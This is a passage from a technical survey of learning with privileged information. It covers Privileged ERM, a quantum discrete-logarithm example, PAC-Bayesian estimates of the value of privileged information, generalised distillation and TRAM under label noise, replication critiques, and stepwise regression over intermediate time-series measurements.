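This compares two worst-case bounds, for one algorithm and for binary losses, and Sharoni and Sabato say that other variants may be less restricted. Their choice of C = 1 matters a great deal because leaving an example out then adds as much to the loss as getting it wrong, so a pair's total loss is at least the number of mistakes its rule makes. If the learner can also leave nothing out, Privileged ERM always returns a rule that ordinary ERM could have returned.

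The 2010 fast rate relies on a larger C. In the four-point example, setting C to 1 instead of 2.6 shrinks the gap between the best rule and its rival from about 0.10 back to 0.03. Sharoni and Sabato's comparison shows no benefit in this example because both classes have VC dimension 2. Yet Privileged ERM with the larger C picks the right rule far more reliably. Their result rules out a guarantee of improvement for every distribution, but it does not rule out the fast rate under the 2010 assumptions.

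### Saving computation instead of labels

All of this assumes that the learner can find the pair with the fewest errors, which is often computationally infeasible. Practical methods instead minimise a surrogate loss, such as the slack in an SVM. An outlier far on the wrong side of the boundary counts as only one error, but its slack is very large and can pull the boundary towards it. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information could identify such outliers, so that minimising the surrogate comes closer to minimising the errors, but they leave this for future work.

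Bokov, Kohl and colleagues (2026) proved in *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* that privileged information can make an infeasible computation easy. In their setting, a quantum computer calculates extra features for each training input without access to the labels, and the finished rule must run on an ordinary computer.

The rule to be learned is a kind of encryption with a secret key y, a string of n bits that also serves as a number. The learner knows a large prime p and a number g, and all arithmetic is modulo p. Each input is a list of n powers of g, h₁ to hₙ. The label consists of g^y and, for each position i, the product hᵢ^y·g^(yᵢ), where yᵢ is the i-th bit of the key. The quantum computer supplies the discrete logarithm of each hᵢ, which is the exponent rᵢ for which hᵢ = g^(rᵢ). The learner can then compute hᵢ^y as (g^y)^(rᵢ) and divide the product by it. This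 leaves g^(yᵢ), which is g if the bit is 1 and 1 if the bit is 0.

For example, let p = 23 and g = 2, and let the key be the number 6, so that g^y is 18 modulo 23. At a position where the key has a 1, the input 8 gives 8⁶·2 = 3 modulo 23. If the learner knows that 8 = 2³, it can divide 3 by 18³ to get 2, so the bit is 1. The learner can recover the whole key this way from one labelled example, and can then easily label new inputs.

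If a variant of the Diffie–Hellman assumption from cryptography holds, no efficient classical learner can predict the labels without the exponents. But a learner with unlimited time could try every key, and it would also need only one labelled example. The privileged information therefore reduces the computation needed but not the number of labelled examples.

The features give a general advantage only if they come with the labelled inputs. The exponents do not depend on the key, so if they were useful on separate, unlabelled inputs, someone could compute one list of them in advance and give it to every classical learner. Bokov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed distribution of inputs, this would remove the advantage over learners that receive such advice.

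*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes privileged information that is in principle computable from the data, but that the model can't extract efficiently, from information that is missing from the limited data the model has. Discrete logarithms are an example of the first kind, because the input determines them, and a record of what went wrong during surgery is an example of the second. Only information that the inputs lack can reduce the number of labels needed by a learner with unlimited computing power.

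Bokov and colleagues also tested SVM+ on a physics problem, using simulated data and no quantum computer. The learner used two parameters of the system to predict which of three phases a chain of 31 atoms was in. The privileged information consisted of order parameters, which measure how regularly the excited atoms are spaced. SVM+ did about as well as an ordinary SVM when the training examples were spread evenly. It was 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate when it had 15 to 40 training examples concentrated heavily near the boundaries between phases.

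The phase labels come from comparing the order parameters with a threshold of 0.8, so the privileged information shows how close each example is to a boundary, which is nearly the ideal difficulty score. The experimenters chose the settings of both methods using 40 training examples and kept them for the smaller sets, so the results for 15 examples depend on more than 15 labels. They compared SVM+ with an ordinary SVM and a transformer, but not with SVM+ given shuffled order parameters, so we don't know how much it would have gained from those.

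### Learners that always or never have the information

Suppose a coin flip decides every label and the training records include the result of each flip. A learner that also has the result at test time makes no mistakes. Without it, any rule is wrong half the time, however the learner was trained. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* argues that theory offers little justification for when knowledge should transfer to a model that lacks the privileged information.

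Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, distinguish the potential of privileged information from its realisation. The potential is the difference in true error between a learner that always has the information, even at test time, and one that never has it. Some of this potential is realised if a learner that has the information only during training still does better than one that never has it. In the coin-flip example, the potential is 50 percentage points, but none of it can be realised.

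A deployment map turns each rule that uses both x and x\* into a rule that uses x alone. One such map averages the rule's predictions over the values of x\*, weighted by how likely each value is given x. If a rule predicts recovery with probability 90% for patients without a complication and 30% for those with one, and a fifth of similar patients have a complication, the deployed rule predicts 78%. Building this map requires knowing how likely complications are for each kind of patient, and the map must not depend on the training sample.

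For SVM+, the map keeps the prediction rule and drops the correcting function. Distillation gives another map. A bad map can discard everything the learner has learned, for example by turning every rule into the same fixed one. The framework also assumes that the privileged information doesn't depend on the learner, so it excludes comments on the learner's own mistakes.

### The log-partition criterion

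Bokov and colleagues estimate the potential from training data with PAC-Bayes theory, which studies learners that output a probability distribution over rules. The learner starts with a prior π, chosen before it has any data, and ends with a posterior ρ. Let t(h) be the average training loss of rule h, and t(ρ) its average over rules drawn from ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. For losses between 0 and 1, a theorem by Olivier Catoni states that with probability at least 1−δ the expected true loss is at most

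G( t(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)]/λ ),

where λ sets how much weight the data gets against the prior, and G(x) = (1−e^(−λx/n))/(1−e^(−λ/n)) is an increasing function.

The learner wants the posterior with the lowest bound, so it minimises λt(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π). The solution is the Gibbs posterior, which gives each rule the weight

ρ(h) = π(h)·e^(−λt(h))/Z.

Z is the partition function, the prior average of e^(−λt(h)), and it makes the weights add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log(ρ(h)/π(h)) = −λt(h) − log Z. The average of the left-hand side over ρ is KL(ρ‖π), so

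λt(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = −log Z.

The lowest bound is therefore G([−log Z + log(1/δ)]/λ). The same steps for the learner that always has the information give the same expression with its own partition function, Z\*. Since G is increasing, that learner has the lower bound exactly when

ΔZ = log Z\* − log Z > 0.

With two rules of equal prior weight, ten training examples and λ = 10, each mistake multiplies a rule's weight by 1/e. Without privileged information, the first rule makes two mistakes and the second makes three, so Z is ½(e⁻² + e⁻³), or 0.093. With privileged information, the first rule makes no mistakes and the second still makes three, so Z\* is 0.525. ΔZ is therefore 1.7, and for δ = 0.05 the bound falls from 66% to 48%.

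Each of these figures is an upper limit, so the true errors could be 20% without the information and 30% with it. Proving that the potential is positive requires a lower limit on the error of the learner without the information. Bokov and colleagues get one by applying Catoni's theorem to 1 minus the loss. In the two-rule example this lower limit is below zero, so it cannot show that the potential is positive.

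A deeper problem with the criterion for realisation is that the deployed learner's bound can't be lower than that of the learner that never had the information. At deployment, both learners use rules of x alone, with the same prior and the same training loss, and the learner without the information already has the posterior that minimises the bound, as the derivation above shows. This contradicts Bokov and colleagues' statement that the deployed learner has the lower bound if ΔZ is large enough to outweigh what deployment loses. Their stricter test, which compares the deployed learner's upper limit with a lower limit for the other learner, can't succeed either. The theory can measure potential, but it can't certify that any of it is realised at deployment.

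### Clusters and noisy labels

Bokov and colleagues use two experiments to check whether ΔZ nevertheless tracks the improvement on new data. Both experiments use unbounded losses, so Catoni's theorem does not apply directly, and the researchers treat ΔZ as a diagnostic.

In the first experiment, the learner used eight points to estimate a probability density made up of two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The privileged information was the cluster each point came from. The experimenters varied the overlap and averaged the results over 14 random datasets for each setting. The correlation between ΔZ and the improvement in log-likelihood on new points was 0.911, and both increased as the clusters moved apart.

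ΔZ was never positive in this experiment, because the density of a point together with its cluster can't exceed the density of the point alone. The criterion therefore always favoured the learner without the cluster labels, even where the labels helped. Z is the sum of Z\* over every way of assigning the eight points to the clusters, so ΔZ is the logarithm of the probability that a learner without the labels gives to the true assignment. The two clusters have the same prior, so swapping their names leaves Z\* unchanged. This probability is therefore at most one half, and ΔZ at most −0.69. ΔZ was highest where the clusters were easiest to recognise from the points alone. The result supports using changes in ΔZ to rank the settings, but not the rule that a positive value is the sign of useful information.

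The second experiment used 50 training points in the plane, with a circle separating the classes. The experimenters corrupted training labels near the circle and supplied a noisy measurement of each point's distance from it. A Gaussian process classifier used this measurement to give less weight to labels near the boundary. As the measurement became noisier, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy on clean test labels both fell towards zero.

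The fall to zero is partly built into the model, which adds label noise with variance σ₀e^(−|x\*|/τ), where x\* is the measured distance and σ₀ and τ are constants. When the measurement is very noisy, |x\*| is usually large, so the added variance is close to zero and the model reduces to its baseline. As with SVM+, a fairer control would be to shuffle accurate distances among the points.

Neither experiment measures a saving in labels. The first has no labels apart from the privileged ones, and the second uses 50 examples throughout.

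## Distilling a teacher that saw more than its student

Privileged information is useful only if some of its benefit carries over to a rule that uses the ordinary inputs alone. The most common way to try to achieve this is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used it in 2015 to replace large models with small ones. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) made the teacher better informed rather than larger, and called the method generalised distillation.

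### Two stages

In the first stage, the teacher learns to predict the labels from the privileged information x\*. Many later versions also give it the ordinary inputs x, which matters a great deal. The teacher then scores each class for every training example. Dividing the scores by a temperature T and applying the softmax function turns them into probabilities, called soft labels. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2. The higher temperature therefore gives more weight to the class the teacher ranks second.

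In the second stage, the student sees only x and minimises the average of

(1−λ)·ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ·ℓ(s, f(x)),

where y is the true label, s the soft label, f(x) the student's prediction and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. The imitation weight λ runs from 0, where the student ignores the teacher, to 1, where it ignores the true labels. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms add up to the loss on a single blended label, (1−λ)y + λs. Distillation passes on the privileged information only by changing the labels in the training set, whereas SVM+ does so only by changing the weights of the examples.

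### What a student can take over

Vapnik and Izmailov set two conditions for this kind of transfer. The teacher's rule must be more accurate than the one the student would find alone, and the student must be able to approximate the teacher's knowledge with functions of its own inputs.

In one example, a pathologist describes each biopsy image in a few specialised phrases. Because the description comes from the image, the best rule based on descriptions can't beat the best rule based on images. The teacher is ahead only because a rule over a few phrases has a small VC dimension and takes fewer labels to learn than a rule over pixels. A teacher with a record of complications during surgery easily meets the first condition, but the student's inputs lack that information, so it may be unable to represent the rule the teacher learned.

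Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transfer and Marginalize* that a student that sees only x comes closest to the teacher, in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, by predicting the average of the teacher's predictions over the values of x\* that are possible given x. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the equivalent result for language models.

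Averaging can remove everything useful from the teacher's signal, as an example in *PAST* (2026) shows. The task is to write T bits that are all equal, and the student writes random ones. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's own attempt and writes that bit T times, so it always succeeds. The student can't foresee its last bit, and averaged over both possibilities, the teacher's next bit is a fair coin flip. The student already writes its bits that way, so imitation changes nothing, and with T = 10 the student still succeeds 1 time in 512.

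### Do soft labels speed up learning?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues make the theoretical case for generalised distillation by adding the errors from two steps, the teacher learning from the data and the student learning from the teacher. They assume that, with n examples, the student alone would learn at the slow rate, 1/√n, the teacher learns at the fast rate, 1/n, and the student learns from the teacher at a rate of 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. The student's excess error is then at most about (C_s + C_t)/n^α, where C_s and C_t are the capacities of the student's and teacher's classes of rules, plus any error from what those classes can't represent.

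The argument depends on α being greater than ½, which they do not prove. They believe it holds in general because a soft label contains more information than a hard one.

That is true when x determines the soft label. If the teacher's log-odds are a linear function of x, the student can solve for that function exactly, as it could with the oracle's slacks.

The answer changes when x does not determine the soft label. In the earlier example of surgery patients, the probability of recovery is 90% without a complication, 30% with one and 78% overall. A perfect teacher supplies soft labels of 0.9 and 0.3, which have a variance of 0.058, while the actual outcomes have a variance of 0.172. The student therefore needs about a third as many examples with soft labels as with outcomes to estimate the 78% equally well, though its error still shrinks like 1/√n.

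Even that saving requires a teacher that already knows the two probabilities. A teacher that has to learn them from the same patients may save nothing. Suppose eight patients had no complication and seven of them recovered, while two had a complication and one recovered. The teacher predicts a 7/8 chance of recovery for the first group and 1/2 for the second. A student that averages the ten predictions gets (8·7/8 + 2·1/2)/10, or 80%. It would have got the same answer by averaging the outcomes, because eight of the ten patients recovered.

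### The exact result for linear regression

The same cancellation happens in linear regression. Let the rows of X be the inputs of n examples, the rows of Z their privileged features, and y the list of labels. Ordinary least squares gives the student the weights

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

A teacher that fits y by least squares on X and Z together predicts Py, where P is the projection onto all linear combinations of the columns of X and Z. The student then fits these predictions and gets (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀPy. The columns of X are among those that P projects onto, so PX = X. Since P is symmetric, XᵀP = (PX)ᵀ = Xᵀ, and the student's weights are

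(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀPy = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = ŵ.

The distilled student is identical to the ordinary one for every imitation weight and every dataset on which ŵ is defined, however informative the privileged features are.

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reach a slightly different result in an appendix to *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*. They assume labels of the form y = x·w\* + z·v\* + noise, with d_x inputs and d_z privileged features that are all independent standard normal variables, and noise of variance σ². The expected squared error of ŵ is then

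d_x(σ² + ‖v\*‖²)/(n − d_x − 1).

For the distilled student, they report the same expression except that the denominator under σ² is n − d_x − d_z − 1. With 100 examples and ten features of each kind, this would make the error from noise 13% larger.

The reported increase is an artefact of an approximation. In their derivation, the noise affects the student's weights through two terms, and they drop the second because its variance is only of order 1/n². The increase exactly equals the variance of the dropped term, so putting the term back cancels it. Their practical conclusion, that distillation on the same examples doesn't help here, is still correct.

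### Teachers that leave things out

The identity applies only when the teacher receives both x and x\*. The original method gives the teacher only x\*, which can help. Suppose each of the d_z privileged features is a linear combination of the d_x inputs. The teacher then has only d_z weights to estimate, and a student fitted to the teacher's predictions on the same examples reproduces the teacher's rule exactly. The student therefore gets a rule with d_z free weights instead of d_x. If the teacher were also given x, its extra freedom would cancel this gain.

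Four simulations by Lopez-Paz and colleagues fit this account. Each used 200 training examples with 50 inputs, and the figures are test accuracies averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Inputs without measurement noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three inputs that determine every label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
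| Three relevant inputs, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first and third simulations, the privileged information is a simple function of x, and the teacher estimates a rule over one or three numbers instead of 50. In the first simulation, label noise flips about 4.5% of the labels, so the distilled student has nearly the best possible accuracy.

The other two simulations do not meet the second condition. In the second, no rule based on the noisy inputs can be right more than 75% of the time, and the distilled student's gain of two points towards that limit was not statistically significant. In the fourth, nothing in x shows which three inputs matter for a given example.

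A teacher that sees only x\* can also do harm. If x\* is independent of x, its predictions are pure noise to the student.

### Unlabelled examples with privileged features

Extra examples with x and x\* but no label change the result. A teacher trained on the ten patients can also make predictions for 990 others whose records show whether they had a complication but not whether they recovered. If 30% of all 1,000 patients had a complication, the student's estimate becomes 0.7·7/8 + 0.3·1/2, or about 76%, instead of 80%. The student still relies on ten outcomes for the recovery rates, but it estimates the frequency of complications from 1,000 patients.

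Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, analyse this for the linear model above. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, the student's expected squared error is

d_x·σ²/(n − d_x − d_z − 1) + d_x·‖v\*‖²/(n + m − d_x − 1),

plus a remainder that is negligible when m is large. (It is the term that Provodin and colleagues dropped, and at m = 0 it can't be ignored.) The variation that the privileged features explain now averages out over all n + m examples, while the remaining noise still averages out over n.

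Suppose there are ten ordinary features and ten privileged ones, and the privileged features explain four times as much variance as the noise. With 100 labelled examples, the error is 0.56 without distillation and 0.17 with distillation on 900 unlabelled examples. An ordinary fit would need about 310 labels to do as well. Even with unlimited unlabelled examples, distillation would only match an ordinary fit on about 406 labels, because the noise in the 100 labels remains.

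Yang and colleagues found a benefit that Provodin and colleagues attribute mostly to the unlabelled data rather than the privileged information. In the linear model, though, the student gains only from unlabelled examples that come with privileged features. A teacher that sees only x passes on its own weights unchanged, no matter how many unlabelled examples the student gets.

An experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows the same pattern. The teacher learned from 300 labelled clean images, and the student had to classify versions with added noise. Distillation on those 300 images did not help. Adding the teacher's soft labels for the rest of the 50,000 training images produced a significant improvement.

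### Ranking search results

Yang and colleagues tested distillation on three public collections of search queries, where each query has a list of documents to rank. Their privileged information was the features most strongly correlated with the label. They treated queries without any positive label as unlabelled, which left relatively few labelled ones. The score in the table, NDCG@8, is 1 when the first eight places have the best possible order.

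| Collection | Labelled queries | No teacher | Teacher sees x | Teacher sees x\* | Teacher sees both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | about 360 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Istella | about 2,050 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Web30k | about 640 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.205 | 0.252 |

The teacher that sees only x is the right control because it separates the effect of privileged features from that of distillation itself. On all three collections, the gain came almost entirely from the privileged features. The gain grew as positive labels became rarer. The absolute scores are slightly inflated because the experimenters used test scores to decide when to stop each training run.

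The task was to rank products in Amazon's search logs by how likely a shopper was to buy them. Clicks predict purchases very well, but they happen only after the ranking is shown. A teacher with access to clicks scored 2.12 times as high as the baseline, but its student scored 1.08 times as high. Distillation without privileged features reached 1.03, and a model that first learned to predict clicks and then purchases reached 1.08 without a teacher. A teacher that saw which products the shopper had added to the cart scored higher, at 2.29, but its student scored slightly lower, at 1.07.

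Yang and colleagues explain this with the formula above, in which each added privileged feature subtracts one from the number of labelled examples in the first denominator. In their simulation, the noise variance is 225 and the weights of the ten privileged features run from 10 down to 1. With plenty of unlabelled data, the weakest feature is worth adding only if the labelled examples outnumber the features already in use by more than about 226.

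The formula doesn't explain why a single feature can be too predictive, because with the number of features fixed, it always favours the more informative one. Yang and colleagues found that a feature almost identical to the label made a worse teacher than a less accurate feature did. This is probably because their unlabelled queries are not a random sample. Every label in them is zero, so a teacher that can infer the label from the feature scores all their documents as irrelevant. When they treated these queries as ordinary negative examples on the Yahoo data, the student's score for the first 16 places fell from 0.592 to 0.547.

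### TRAM

Collier and colleagues train the teacher and student at the same time in a single network. Their method, TRAM ("transfer and marginalize"), first turns x into internal features. One output head predicts the label from those features and x\*, and a second head predicts it from the features alone. Only the first head's errors change the shared features. The deployed model uses the second head.

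The method is meant for noisy labels. If one annotator answers at random, a network without privileged information has to distort its features to fit those answers. A network that also receives the identity of each label's annotator as input can attribute the errors to that annotator without distorting its features.

Collier and colleagues tried this on three datasets. In CIFAR-10H, the privileged information is each annotator's identity, reaction time and experience, and 79% of the labels were correct. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, 16 existing models and one that guessed at random supplied the labels, and 68% were correct. Civil Comments contains online comments labelled for kinds of abuse, and the privileged information is the identity groups the comments mention. The figures are percentage accuracies.

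| Method | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privileged information | 67.0 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
| Distillation, teacher sees x | 70.1 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| Distillation, teacher sees x and x\* | 70.2 | 72.7 | 97.8 |
| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 | 98.2 |
| TRAM with a privileged teacher's soft labels | 71.8 | 73.8 | 98.2 |

Giving the teacher privileged information improved on plain distillation by at most 0.1 points. On the two image datasets, TRAM alone did no better than distillation without privileged information. The combination in the last row did best, but the comparison doesn't include a TRAM network trained on soft labels from an ordinary teacher, so we can't tell how much the privileged teacher contributed.

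Their theoretical analysis is inconclusive. They prove that privileged information can lower the error of linear regression, but they assume that the deployed model has access to the average value of x\* for every x. In practice, learning that function would take many examples with privileged features. The function may also be nonlinear, which would let the deployed model fit patterns that the linear baseline can't.

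### The experiments of 2024

By then, several applied papers had reported success. *Detection under Privileged Information* (2016), for example, reported significant improvements in security detection. Provodin and colleagues reran the original experiments on generalised distillation and TRAM and concluded that there was no solid evidence of knowledge transfer in realistic settings.

They began with the two simulations in which distillation had worked, and enlarged the training sets.

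| Labelled examples | Distance known: distilled | Distance known: student alone | Relevant inputs known: distilled | Relevant inputs known: student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | not tested | not tested | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The shrinking gap that they present as a weakness is what a method that saves labels should produce, because both learners eventually approach the same best rule. Here a learner with a teacher does as well with 200 labels as a learner without one does with about 2,000. Their stronger objection is that no real teacher could supply such information, because it nearly gives away the answer.

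The experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is more damaging. The teacher was trained on images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student on the same images reduced to 7 by 7, with 300 or 500 training examples. The original experiment stopped after 50 passes through the data, when the distilled student was clearly ahead. When Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer, the difference quickly disappeared. Distillation hadn't saved computation either, because the teacher first needed 50 passes of its own.

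They also found an error in an experiment on predicting the forces in a robot arm. The original code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so a higher temperature pushed the student's targets towards zero. Replacing the teacher with a list of zeros gave the best student.

For TRAM, they repeated a simulation by Collier and colleagues but replaced the privileged information with zeros. In the original simulation, 30% of the labels are random, the rest follow a sine wave, and the privileged information marks the random ones. TRAM did just as well without this information, so its faster training in this simulation comes from the network's design. A network without the second head caught up with enough training.

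However, one of their criticisms of TRAM, that it doesn't recover the original sine wave, is unfair. Given only x, a model that minimises squared error should predict the average label at each x. Because the random labels average zero, that average is a sine wave 0.7 times as high as the original. Both networks learned this lower wave.

Finally, they tested both methods on four real datasets. The privileged information was clicks and cart additions for predicting purchases, personal data such as age and income for predicting heart disease, and some of the original features for the other two. The first two rows give a ranking score where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two give percentage accuracy.

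| Task | Teacher | No privileged information | Generalised distillation | TRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by returning customers | 73.2 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Heart disease | 67.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Smoking and drinking | 73.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 |

The teachers outperformed the ordinary models by 1 to 10 points, so the privileged information was useful to a model that had it, but the students did no better than the ordinary models.

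The linear identity would lead one to expect this result for generalised distillation. The teachers were given both x and x\*, and teacher and student learned from the same labelled examples, with no unlabelled ones. The students were also small, with two layers, and three of the datasets had roughly 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 examples, of which 70% were for training. With so many labels, privileged information could do little to reduce the number needed. The test is good evidence against using these methods on large labelled tables of data, but it provides little evidence about cases where labels are scarce.

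### Large networks and wrong labels

Unlike the linear model, large networks can memorise individual training examples, including wrong labels. Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, tested whether privileged information prevents this. They trained networks on versions of image datasets with many wrong labels and measured accuracy against correct labels. They tested both standard TRAM and a variant that adds a unique random vector to each example's privileged information.

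| Dataset | Correct training labels | No privileged information | Distillation, teacher sees x | Distillation, teacher sees x and x\* | TRAM | TRAM with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 35.4% | 55.0 | 47.9 | 45.4 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10N | 59.8% | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 59.8% | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| ImageNet-PI | 16.2% | 47.7 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.9 |

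TRAM improved accuracy by 9.9 points on CIFAR-10H and 5.6 on ImageNet-PI, where the privileged information describes each label separately. It did not help on the other two datasets, which only provide averages over batches of labels. The gains are substantial for information such as reaction times, which takes almost no effort to record. The experimenters stopped each run at its best accuracy on held-out noisy labels, so overtraining of the baseline alone does not explain the gains.

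TRAM achieves this in a less intuitive way than the story about careless annotators suggests. When the experimenters marked for the network exactly which labels were wrong, accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 63.3%, slightly below the result with the annotator data. Accuracy rose to 67.8% when they also supplied the wrong label itself, but only for the mislabelled examples. The first head could then memorise the errors without using the image, which left the shared features free to learn from the correct labels. When they supplied the label for every example, the first head could predict the labels without the image, so the shared features learned little and accuracy fell to 38.3%.

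This explains why random vectors help. A vector unique to each example gives the first head something to memorise, although it contains no information about the annotator or the image. On CIFAR-10N, the original privileged information brought no gain, while the random vectors added 3.4 points. Part of TRAM's success elsewhere may have the same cause, and shuffling the annotator data among the examples would show how much.

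Methods that use no privileged information are also competitive. One called SOP, which estimates the error in each label directly, reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10N, well above TRAM, but only 59.2% on CIFAR-10H. Combining SOP with TRAM gave the best results on all three CIFAR datasets, including 70.9% on CIFAR-10H.

Collier and colleagues found that TRAM's advantage on ImageNet fell from 0.8 to 0.3 points when they used a network a quarter of the size. They concluded that TRAM helps networks with enough capacity to fit noise. Provodin and colleagues suggest instead that the full-size network hadn't finished training. Collier and colleagues' explanation fits the later results better, and it also accounts for why TRAM failed in Provodin and colleagues' tests, which used small networks.

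### Distillation in 2026

Researchers are still developing the method for recommender systems, as in *HME-PFD* (2026), and have extended it to new tasks, such as following objects in video in *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026). In the tracking paper, the teacher and student have the same architecture and capacity and differ only in the information they receive.

Most recent controlled tests concern language models and models that also process images, and the teacher is often a copy of the student. They confirm that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helps the student. *VC-OPD* (2026) compared teachers that saw the reasoning, the answer, a caption or a visual cue related to the question, and found that the more accurate teacher did not necessarily produce the better student. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026)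 reports that the same reference material can help or harm depending on which of the student's attempts are used for training.

In *DOPD* (2026), language-model students whose teacher saw the final answer did worse than those whose teacher saw nothing extra. The largest gains, of 8.3 and 10.4 points, came from hints that outlined the steps without carrying them out.

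## Observations made between the input and the outcome

In linear regression, a teacher that sees both the inputs and the privileged information does not change what its student learns. The learner can gain if it can also assume that the privileged information lies on the path from the input to the outcome. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from today's examination how a patient will be in four years. Its training records also contain the check-ups in between, which a new patient has not had yet. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm that uses such records and proved that, for one class of problems, its average error is never larger than that of ordinary regression, whatever the number of records.

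### The stepwise estimator

Let X₁ be the baseline measurements, X₂ to X_T the later ones, and Y the outcome. Karlsson and colleagues assume that the series is Markov, which means that each set of measurements depends on the past only through the set just before it, and that Y depends only on X_T. Anything in the first examination that matters for the outcome must therefore show up in the second. They also assume linear links with Gaussian noise:

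X_{t+1} = A_tᵀX_t + noise, and Y = βᵀX_T + noise.

Direct regression fits Y to X₁ by least squares and ignores everything in between. The stepwise estimator, which they call LuPTS, fits each link separately by least squares and multiplies the results:

θ̂ = Â₁Â₂⋯Â_{T−1}β̂.

The finished rule is a linear function of X₁ alone, just as in direct regression.

With one intermediate measurement, this method is the same as generalised distillation from a teacher whose only input is X₂. The teacher learns β̂, and a student that regresses the teacher's predictions on X₁ gets (X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀX₂β̂, which is Â₁β̂. The Markov assumption justifies leaving X₁ out of the teacher's input.

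### A chain of three numbers

Let X₁ have variance 1, let X₂ be X₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, and let Y be X₂ plus independent noise of variance 1. The learner has to estimate the slope of Y on X₁, which is 1. With n records, the variance of the least-squares slope is about the noise variance divided by the product of n and the input variance.

In direct regression, the noise from both links adds up, so the variance of the estimated slope is about 2/n. In the stepwise estimator, the first link has noise of variance 1 and an input of variance 1, so its slope estimate has variance 1/n. The second link has the same noise, but its input X₂ has variance 2, so its slope estimate has variance 1/(2n). Both slopes are close to 1, so the variance of their product is about the sum, 1.5/n. For the same variance, the stepwise estimator needs 75 records where direct regression needs 100.

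The saving comes from the second link, from X₂ to Y. Two patients who start out alike but differ at the second examination provide evidence about how X₂ affects Y, while direct regression treats the difference between their outcomes as noise. If X₂ were an exact function of X₁, there would be no such pairs. If Y were an exact function of X₂, the second link would add no noise to direct regression. Karlsson and colleagues show that the two methods coincide in both cases.

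Longer chains save more. With ten links of the same kind, direct regression has a variance of 10/n. The input of the t-th link has variance t, so the stepwise estimator has a variance of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/n, or about 2.9/n. This saving depends on using the order of the measurements. If a teacher fits the outcome to all nine intermediate measurements at once, its student has a variance of 9.5/n, only slightly better than direct regression.

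Records without an outcome also help estimate the first link. For example, a patient who enrolled a year ago has X₁ and X₂ but no Y yet. In the three-number chain, an unlimited supply of such records reduces the variance to 0.5/n, so the learner needs a quarter as many outcomes as direct regression.

All of these savings are constant factors. The error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as n grows, unlike in the theory of SVM+.

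### Why the stepwise estimator is never worse

For Gaussian-linear systems, the theorem of Karlsson and colleagues states that the stepwise estimator is unbiased and that its mean squared error is

MSE(θ̂_stepwise) = MSE(θ̂_direct) − E[Var(θ̂_direct | θ̂_stepwise)].

The last term is an average of variances, so it can't be negative. The result holds for any distribution of X₁ and any sample size at which least squares is defined. It is an exact comparison of errors, whereas most of the theory of privileged information compares upper bounds.

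Each X_t in a dataset is a fitted value plus a residual, and the proof relies on flipping the sign of all the residuals at one step. Least-squares residuals are orthogonal to the inputs of their own regression, so the flipped data give the same fitted link. Because the noise is Gaussian, the flipped data are also as probable as the original data. Averaged over all datasets with the same fitted links, each X_t therefore equals its fitted value, and so does Y. Direct regression on those averages returns the product of the links. The stepwise estimate is thus the average of the direct estimates over all datasets that share its links, and by the Rao–Blackwell theorem such averaging can only reduce the variance of an unbiased estimator.

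Guo and Perković (2020), in *Efficient Least Squares for Estimating Total Effects under Linearity and Causal Sufficiency*, studied linear systems with independent noise and no hidden common causes. They proved that, in large samples, no other regular estimator that uses only the sample covariances has a smaller variance than theirs, even if the noise is not Gaussian. On a chain, their estimator is the stepwise one.

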